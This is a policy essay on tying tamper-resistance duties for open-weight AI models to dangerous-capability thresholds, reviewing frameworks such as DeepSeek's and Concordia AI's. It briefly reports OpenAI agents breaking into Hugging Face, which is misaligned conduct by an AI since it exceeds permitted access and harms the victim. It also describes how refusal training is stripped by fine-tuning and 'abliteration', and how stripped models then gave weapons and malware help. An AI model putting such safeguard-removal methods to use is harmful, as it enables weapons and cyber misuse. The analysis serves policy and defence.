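# Tying Tamper-Resistance Requirements for Open-Weight AI Models to Dangerous Capability Thresholds

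## Open weights, tampering and capability thresholds

An open-weight AI model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model uses to turn an input into an output. A typical language model has billions of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and whatever the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry or programming is stored in them. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, an explainer of October 2026, the term differs from "open source", which refers to public source code, though some models are both.

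OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all publish weights for some of their models, as do Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. In CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, who runs the group Tech Against Terrorism, warns about the dangers of open weights but also explains why organisations want them: they cost less, keep data private and don't make users depend on a foreign supplier. They can also be useful for security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models blocked its reverse engineering as a suspected attack. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while conceding that the risks were real. Dario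 Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which did not sign, replied that open weights might well make safeguards harder to develop, not easier.

### Which protections travel with the weights

A safeguard here means anything built into a model to stop it from giving dangerous help. A familiar example is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline requests such as how to make a nerve agent. Companies that host a closed model on their own servers also add controls outside the model. They filter requests and answers, have staff watch for patterns of misuse, and can shut accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

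*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why none of these safeguards works once a model's weights are published. A filter is a separate program, which a person running the model at home can leave switched off. Monitoring works only if requests pass through the developer's servers, and an account ban works only if users need an account. The only safeguards included in the download are those the developer has built into the weights themselves, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them.

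The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters so that it writes better ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit whatever examples the user supplies, including examples of a model answering questions it would once have refused. Tampering means changing a released model to undo a safeguard or add a harmful ability, whether by fine-tuning or by editing its weights or internal activations (the values it computes while processing an input). It differs from a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around a safeguard. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged and works on both open and closed models.

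Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards from closed models, since some vendors sell it as a service. CTC at West Point cites research in which ten hostile examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning stripped the safety behaviour from a commercial model. Unlike the developer of an open model, the vendor still controls the weights and can inspect the fine-tuning data or stop offering the service. Other researchers used a single graphics card and spent less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to about one percent.

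### How refusal training comes undone

Developers usually train a model on an enormous body of general text, then teach it to decline certain requests in a much shorter phase of safety training. Most of the knowledge needed to answer those requests remains in the model. Researchers have also found that refusal corresponds to a concentrated, identifiable pattern in a model's activations, so someone who locates the pattern can suppress it and leave most of the rest of the model unchanged. Practitioners call this "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". It needs no training data, and free software now automates it.

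The Financial Times and Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, published the best-known demonstration of removing a model's safeguards on 25 May 2026. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist used a free tool to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about lethal doses of biological agents and wrote working malware. An altered copy of Google's Gemma 3 gave instructions for using chemical agents and produced child exploitation content. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the safeguards from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its public release. Google called the technique a known technical challenge for all open models. Meta declined to comment and pointed to its framework for advanced models.

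Akerman's detailed account gives the ten-minute figure only for Llama 3.3, but the opening summary extends it to models from Google, OpenAI and others. Curry (2026), in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*, also applies "minutes" to Gemma 3.

Alice had run a more systematic test a month earlier. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that the company gave six models 110 dangerous requests, on subjects from biological weapons to phishing, before and after using a tool to remove safety training. The altered versions answered between 96 and 100 percent of them. One of the six was an uncensored model used as a control. The other five, which had real safety training, complied with 5.8 percent of harmful requests beforehand and 98.0 percent afterwards, or 539 of 550, according to the research report, Alice (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron went from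 refusing everything to refusing nothing. Orr concludes that the strength of the original safety training made no difference to how well it resisted removal. The test covered only five such models and one tool, and Alice has a commercial interest in the problem, but Hadley's separate benchmark is consistent with Orr's conclusion. Two stripped models in that benchmark, which third parties had put on public repositories, complied with 89 and 100 percent of harmful requests.

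These tests measure whether a model complies, so one that agrees to help and then confidently gives wrong answers counts as fully compliant. Llama 3.3, which Meta released in December 2024, was also well behind the frontier by the time the Financial Times tested it. The results are strong evidence that almost anyone who wants to remove ordinary refusal training can do so, but weak evidence about how much danger this adds, which depends on the model's knowledge and abilities.

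There is also some dispute about whether removing refusals makes a model less capable. Akerman says that a stripped model keeps its full capabilities. CTC at West Point, citing more recent research, reports measurable degradation in some stripped models and calls the process uncertain at frontier scale. Researchers have nonetheless demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters. Nobody has shown that removal reliably damages a model's dangerous abilities. If it did, refusal training would protect more than the compliance figures suggest.

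There is clearly demand for models stripped of their guardrails. In April 2026 Alice counted over 4,800 models on Hugging Face with the tag "abliterated", and by October a search for the word returned more than 8,000, though the two counts may not cover quite the same thing. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that when a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, another recommended the free tool that Alice had tested.

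### Why nobody can take a release back

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show how hosted and open-weight models differ when a fault is found after release. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better one and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

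Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the fact that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* recounts an example. People discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually came down from official distribution, but copies still circulate widely.

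A model's size limits who can run it, though not permanently. A hobbyist can't run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but Hadley points out that anyone with enough hardware could remove its safeguards and rent out access from a permissive country. Customers would then need only an account.

A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard survives tampering therefore has to find out before publication. The time available can be short. Moonshot began serving Kimi K3 from its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government testing bodies, reported on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Their tests covered the hosted version, and nobody outside the company knows what a determined attacker could elicit from the weights.

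### The terms of a threshold rule

Tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands before it fails. Refusal training that collapses after twenty steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, has much less of it than a safeguard that holds for five thousand. Casper and colleagues write that attackers can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that outside testers have broken even defences built to resist tampering within several hundred steps. They see making tampering onerous as the realistic aim.

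A tamper-resistance requirement needs to specify how difficult tampering must be, using an attack budget, which is the amount of resources (computation, data, attempts, skill, money) that a safeguard must withstand in a test. A rule might, for example, require a safeguard to hold against one competent engineer with a week, a thousand harmful examples and $500 of rented computing. The choice of unit matters a good deal because a large number of steps can make an attack sound harder than it is. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

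A hazard domain is a field of possible harm that evaluators assess separately, such as biological weapons or cyberattack. Separate assessment makes sense because a model's abilities and safeguards can both be strong in one domain and weak in another. In Hadley's benchmark, models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, the planning of tasks by AI agents and autonomous operations. Harms that fall outside the chosen domains can also go unmeasured. The American government's testing agreements with the major laboratories cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and Hadley criticizes the underlying assumption that terrorist misuse will show up in one of those areas.

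A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability above which stricter duties apply. The Kimi K3 evaluation suggests how one could be set. The testers used a simulated attack with 32 steps, in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. If a regulator set the threshold at an average of step 25, for example, the strongest American systems would be above it and Kimi K3 as hosted would be below it.

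Governments have begun to use thresholds of this sort. Under a US executive order of 2 June 2026, federal agencies must build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", though the accompanying review is voluntary. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes China moving towards free release for basic capabilities, security review for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, expects models to reach a level of cyber ability, and soon afterwards of biological ability, at which real harm becomes possible (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

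### The question and the decisions behind it

Developers could be required to prove tamper resistance before every open-weight release, before none, or only when a model's dangerous capabilities exceed a threshold. Hadley's proposal combines the first and third options. He would have every developer of frontier open-weight models try to remove its models' guardrails before release and publish the results. If the guardrails come off and the capability is high, he would consider a controlled release or no release. He says he knows of no major open-weight release that has published such a test. Casper and colleagues know of one, gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning the model adversarially before release. Either way, current practice is close to having no requirement.

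Anyone who chooses the threshold has further decisions to make:

1. What measurement triggers the duty? It could be the computing power that went into training, a score on a test of dangerous ability, or some combination.
2. How should evaluators measure the model? A test of the model as shipped, with its refusals intact, can miss what an attacker would get from it, and a developer who would rather stay under the line has reason to test gently.
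3. How large an attack budget must the safeguard withstand, and should the budget grow as the model becomes more dangerous?
4. Does crossing the threshold in one hazard domain bring the duty to bear on that domain only, or on the whole model?
5. What happens to the release when the safeguard fails? Publishing anyway and withholding the weights are the two extremes. Alibaba withheld the weights when it launched its newest flagship Qwen model in 2026. Tencent's handling of its Hy4 model the same year suggests a course in between: it reduced the model's cyber abilities before releasing it.

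## Whether to make the requirement depend on capability

A tamper-resistance requirement could apply to every open-weight release, to none, or only to models above a capability threshold, and each option has serious defenders. Few of them discuss tamper resistance by name, because the public argument in 2026 was mostly about whether governments should restrict open weights at all, so their views on a narrower testing duty have to be partly inferred.

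### A duty on every release

The best argument for a universal rule is that some harms don't require frontier capabilities. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) identifies open-weight models as a key driver of sexual deepfakes of real people and of AI-generated child abuse material. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes how offenders can fine-tune an open image model on only a small set of pictures of a particular child. Such a model can't help with pathogens or network intrusion, so a threshold based on weapons or cyberattack capabilities would not cover it.

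Requiring durable safeguards on every open-weight model would also protect careless users. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 50 examples that contained only safe answers, many of them refusals. The model's compliance with requests about biological weapons still rose from zero to 74 percent. A company that customises and hosts a model can therefore put an unguarded version online by accident, whatever the model's level of capability.

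A tamper-resistance requirement is workable only if some safeguard can meet it. For open image models, the main technique is concept unlearning, which alters the weights to remove a concept such as nudity, and *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) points to numerous studies of its weaknesses. If regulators applied a strict durability test to every release today, most models would probably fail, including thousands that could do little harm. *Video Deepfake Abuse* doesn't ask for such a test, and argues that developers and platforms can substantially reduce deepfake abuse without anyone prohibiting powerful open models. It seems better to give abuse imagery its own rule, which would apply whatever the model's size, than to extend a weapons rule to every model.

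Durable safeguards can also make a model less useful. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want more investment in tamper-resistant designs, but they acknowledge criticism that these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail to hold. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on discharge letters uses the same process as an attacker, so a safeguard that resists the attacker may also hinder the hospital. If a model can't help with serious harm, there is no danger to justify making it less useful.

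### A duty on no release

The July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the fullest statement of the case against restriction. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the debut of Kimi K3, which alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching American models at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2026) counted roughly 25 signatories at launch, and the list Microsoft later published has more than 200, including OpenAI.

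According to the letter, open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers, cloud suppliers and chip suppliers, and keep customers from being locked into one provider. The letter also argues that open weights improve safety, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use and a few closed models would be single points of failure. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* makes a related case about competition, but would have laboratories publish capable weights on a predictable schedule only after the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

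In the reply that Anthropic published three days later, Amodei accepted most of the economic argument but disputed the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years of operational work even in the best case.

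The strongest evidence for the defensive argument is that Hugging Face turned to open models when closed ones blocked its investigation of the July break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds that the team used a self-hosted model, GLM 5.2, to finish analysing more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. The episode shows that defenders need a model that will handle real attack code on their own machines. It doesn't quite show that the model must be public, since an operator could keep a vetted private copy for emergencies, as Commey suggests.

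Another version of the no-duty position puts the responsibility on whoever runs the model. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia argue that openness alone doesn't determine risk and that organisations should supply the controls a hosted provider would otherwise handle. This is good advice for organisations such as banks, but people who download a model to attack them won't follow it.

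In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term but would wait for a first serious incident rather than fight for restrictions now. He argues that governments prepare badly for disasters but react forcefully to them, and that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack should come first and provoke a response. He concedes that attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for a small attack to come first. A ban after the first attack would also leave all previously published models in circulation.

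The letter opposes prohibition, and a duty to test a safeguard isn't a prohibition. But if no safeguard passes the test, the duty has the same effect as one. Writing about a bill then before Congress, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that no law can both let anyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risk. Anyone who supports a conditional rule has to accept that it will sometimes stop a release.

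### A duty above a threshold

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals to fully exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and academia. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. He doesn't specify a tamper-resistance test, but one would fit his proposal.

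The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of disparaging open weights to protect its business from cheaper rivals. That is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the threshold, but it doesn't refute the argument. A more awkward problem is that, according to Alexander, the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If so, "models without dangerous capabilities" may soon exclude the models people most want to download.

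Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, take a similar position. They object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss safe to release under its own framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks without comparable evaluations. They want shared standards with clear thresholds, under which more advanced systems would face stricter conditions and some weights might go only to verified users. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the context of release.

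Some experimental evidence supports the claim that safeguards matter more as models become more capable. Dombrowski and colleagues estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its knowledge by its willingness to help. They measured knowledge as accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions. They measured willingness as the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answered, using a test set that included 283 requests about biological weapons. They then fine-tuned each model on 51 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers and measured it again. The safety gap is the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability before and after fine-tuning. The table shows this gap, calculated from their published biology results.

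| Model | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Compliance after fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
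| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

Among the Llama models, the gap doubles between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. It dips at 70 billion because that model already answered 18 percent of the requests as released. Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy except in the smallest Qwen model, as expected if refusal training does not remove a model's knowledge.

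The gap is tiny or negative in the two smallest Qwen models because they answered about three-quarters of the dangerous requests before anyone modified them, and so had hardly any safeguards to remove. A rule triggered by the gap would therefore exempt a highly knowledgeable model that never refused anything. The trigger has to be what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

These figures don't show where the threshold should lie. A fully compliant model that guessed at random on the four-option questions would score 0.25 on the proxy, and the stripped 1-billion-parameter Llama scores only 0.33. The stripped 405-billion-parameter model scores about twice that, at 0.68, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more useful it would be to a bioweapons maker. The experiment also covered only two model families, both with ordinary safety training, and fine-tuning made their answers to harmless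 questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points in the Llama family. The results support tying the requirement to capability in general, but setting the threshold will take better tests.

### What is at stake above the line

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). Shortly before it was written, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 and said it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that open-weight models at that level would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if nobody published such weights and closed models had good safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

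Most of Greenblatt's estimate comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. He puts COVID's toll at about 30 million deaths and thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase nearer 0.33 points or including the risk of pandemics worse than COVID. Greenblatt says the figure is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are. He adds that early, well-publicised attacks might inspire others, as mass shootings have.

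Luca Righetti's model in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a figure one-tenth as large. He assumes that AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that the systems also do well in a study of operational risk. The annual probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker then rises from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which he equates to about 10,000 expected deaths. His increase in probability is larger than Greenblatt's, but his epidemics are much less deadly, at around two million deaths each if the 10,000 counts only deaths from the increase.

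Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives a reason to doubt both. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology and biomedical PhDs a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If expertise were the main obstacle, there should have been more attacks. Perhaps few people who could make a biological weapon want to. The danger would then depend on how many people want one but can't yet make it, and nobody has a good count of them.

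Greenblatt neither urges people worried about AI to campaign against such releases nor advocates for them. He gives roughly a 30 percent chance that AI systems eventually take control from humans, and he thinks open weights reduce that risk by letting outside researchers study models closely and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He estimates that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths, though he calls it uncertain. Leaving takeover risk aside, he considers such releases net harmful, because he values the annual damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion and doubts that open weights add that much to the economy over hosted access. He also says the benefit would shrink if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

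He does support duties short of withholding the weights. He thinks companies that publish such models should evaluate them properly and at least filter virology data out of training, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three even though an attacker could train the knowledge back in. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research by about half, replicate themselves autonomously or significantly accelerate weapons research. His position amounts to a rule with two thresholds, with a modest tamper-resistance duty at the lower one and a case for keeping the weights private at the higher one.

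### Equal capability, unequal risk

Commey uses a welfare model to challenge the idea that capability alone should determine the requirement. The welfare model compares four policies: hosted access only, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It also divides the people affected into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model or obtain a comparable one; opportunistic attackers, who mostly use whatever is easy to get; and defenders spread across many organisations.

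Each group obtains a substitute for the model at some rate, λ, so the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. For each group, release therefore adds the model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group would otherwise still lack a substitute.

Suppose two models are equally capable and equally useful to adversaries and defenders, with usefulness set at 1. For the first model, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, while defenders find them at 1.5 a year, an average wait of eight months. One year ahead, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and only 0.22 to the defenders. For the second model, the rates are Commey's baseline values, 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, and release adds 0.39 to the adversaries and 0.50 to the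 defenders. A capability test would give the two models the same score, even though releasing the first mostly helps adversaries and releasing the second helps defenders slightly more.

Defenders' readiness matters too. Giving selected defenders a model a year early helps only if they deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, the chance of that is about 70 percent. With slow defenders (a deployment rate of 0.5) and fast adversaries (a substitution rate of 4), it falls to 11 percent, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise it.

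Models also spread at different speeds. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. Even if the two were equally dangerous, many more people could run the gpt-oss model.

Commey therefore calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Releasing a model that crosses the threshold can still be the better choice. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not change what that state can do and may deprive defenders of a tool. Release is then better if its yearly benefits, including better defence, minus the extra opportunistic misuse, exceed the one-off loss from an irreversible release multiplied by the discount rate. With the baseline values, 0.38 and 0.35, the net benefits have to exceed about 0.13 welfare units a year.

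The model assumes that sophisticated adversaries can always strip default safeguards, so the benefit of those safeguards comes from deterring opportunists. The baseline assumes they prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, a saving of 0.38 units a year. For ordinary refusal training, 62 percent looks high, because free tools can remove it in minutes. If safeguards prevented only 10 percent, the saving would drop to 0.06. Much of the value of a tamper-resistance requirement would come from closing that gap, by making removal too much trouble for people with little skill or money.

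These inputs are illustrative values, not empirical estimates. Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of them, and open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, hosted access in 18.3 percent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 percent. With wider ranges of values, the share for hosted access rose to 32.3 percent and the share for safeguarded weights fell to 33.4 percent. The percentages depend on the chosen values and don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute. A regulator can at least test a model's capability, so it makes sense to use capability to decide when to start an inquiry, and to use whatever evidence exists on substitutes and defenders to decide how demanding the duty should be.

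The availability of similar models is also an easy excuse for releasing another. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, while preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, found it only 1.2 percentage points behind its closed frontier model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably, and OpenAI concluded that its own release wouldn't add substantially to the danger. That reasoning is fair for one model, but every later developer can repeat it by pointing to the last release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial one, which is a reason to keep some absolute limit alongside the comparison with existing models.

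### Capabilities recognised too late

A threshold works only if somebody notices that a model has crossed it before the weights are released. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none. Even careful testing can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 percent chance that OpenAI's o3, properly tested, exceeded the threshold in OpenAI's own policy, and the company had already deployed it without the corresponding safeguards. Özcan and colleagues fear that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse.

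This objection is strong against a rule that waits for proof of danger, but weaker against one that requires the developer to show that the model is below the threshold. Under the second kind of rule, Anthropic's statement that it couldn't rule out a dangerous level of capability in Opus 4 would be enough to trigger the requirement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would add a further margin by treating open-weight models as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured capability than closed ones. A universal requirement would avoid the question of who is exempt, but testers would still have to know which capabilities the safeguard was meant to block.

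Putting the burden of proof on developers would impose the requirement on some harmless models, and the evidence from Paskov and colleagues suggests that most developers in 2025 and early 2026 couldn't have met that burden. It might be tolerable for a laboratory publishing a model near the frontier, but a university releasing a small model would need a much cheaper way to show that it is below the capability threshold.

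## Where current frameworks draw the line for open weights

Most large developers already use capability thresholds to decide how carefully to handle a new model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI and Meta. Under most of these policies, the developer defines a capability level that would pose severe risk, tests each model against it and adds protections if the model crosses it. Many of the usual protections are controls on a hosted service, which don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Chinese companies publish many of the most capable open-weight models. Two Chinese documents from late 2026, one by DeepSeek and one by Concordia AI and Z.AI, set conditions specifically for weights.

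### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (Cheng [程], 2026) gives the fullest account. The file had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (Guancha [观察者网], 2026), which is based on copies that social media users had saved. Guancha, a Chinese news site, gave no reason for the removal, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still applies the policy.

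In the document, DeepSeek commits to continuing with open weights and names four hazard domains. For cyberattacks, it asks whether a model could carry out large-scale attacks. For chemical and biological weapons, it asks whether the model makes any stage easier, from design and acquisition to release and spread. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to sway large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control means a system departs from its intended goals and eventually escapes human direction.

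Within each domain, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight models and with a reference set of frontier models, the most advanced in that domain. The result places the model at one of three levels:

- L1: The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after routine evaluation.
- L2: The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the frontier set. DeepSeek must analyse it against red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes. It must also apply its mitigations strictly, giving priority to those that still work after release, test the model without guardrails, consider a staged release and obtain explicit approval from its ethics committee.
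- L3: The model matches or beats the frontier set. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has documented that margin internally.

Kimi K3 shows why DeepSeek compares models domain by domain. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched front-end coding leaderboard within a day of its debut, yet trailed the best American systems by a wide margin in the government testers' simulated cyberattack. Exame (2026) describes the opposite case, a model that trails the leaders overall but has a worrying ability in one task. Inc. Russia reports that a model reaches L3 if it matches the leading closed systems in a single hazard domain.

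DeepSeek also approves hosted access and the release of weights separately. Exame explains that permission to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API doesn't authorise publishing the weights, so customers might be able to use a model only on DeepSeek's servers. Inc. Russia reports that if the company can't show the safety margin required at L3, it can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities.

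The margin is the strictest condition in the policy and the vaguest. For each harm, DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood, uncertainty, marginal contribution of the release and cumulative contribution, but Cheng points out that the company still has to work out how to quantify the margin. The red lines come from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

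Outsiders have little part in the decision. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, though it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release that confirms it has evaluated the model and summarises the results and the reasons for publishing. Even this would be a change for the industry. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6 percent) from nine leading Chinese companies.

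It is also uncertain how demanding the test without guardrails is. Cheng lists it as a condition for L2, while Guancha reports that DeepSeek will run it on every model it plans to open. The meaning of "without guardrails" is also unclear, and it matters more. DeepSeek's policy distinguishes safety trained into the model from external guardrails on its hosted service, and Guancha describes a test without the service-layer guardrails. On that reading, testers switch off the filters but leave refusal training in place. They would learn how the unmodified model behaves on a home computer, but not what it does after an attacker removes the refusals.

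This could matter for models whose developers have deliberately weakened them. Guancha notes that Alibaba and Tencent recently reduced the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models to make open release safer. A model treated this way would score lower and might fall to L1, but the score would be misleading if a modest amount of fine-tuning restored the ability. DeepSeek's preference for mitigations that last after release is the closest the policy comes to a tamper-resistance requirement. Published accounts do not describe any attack that a mitigation must withstand or any way to rank mitigations by durability.

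### Green, yellow and red zones

Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. It is a companion to the framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its V4 models. The new framework covers only open-weight models whose risky capabilities approach or match the frontier, and it sorts releases into three zones.

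A model is in the green zone if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original and versions others might make, including uncensored ones. Its developer can publish the weights with normal documentation and watch for problems afterwards. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, and the developer should restrict access or widen it gradually, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. A model that crosses a red line is in the red zone, and its developer suspends or postpones the release. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, hosting platforms, defenders and governments have to respond.

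The framework's most distinctive claim is that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, for three reasons. First, people can run open weights anywhere and for any purpose, without monitoring. Second, publication exposes the model to every kind of attacker, from casual users to well-funded teams, and one skilled team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download. Third, evaluators can judge a closed model by how the deployed system behaves, with its refusals and monitoring in place, while the relevant ability of an open model is whatever a well-resourced person can extract by fine-tuning.

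Suppose a regulator decides a closed model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test. An open model scores 50 as released and 62 after fine-tuning, so it would pass if judged on its released score. The regulator could catch it by lowering the threshold for open weights to 50 or by testing the fine-tuned version against the original threshold. Doing both would count the loss of safeguards twice.

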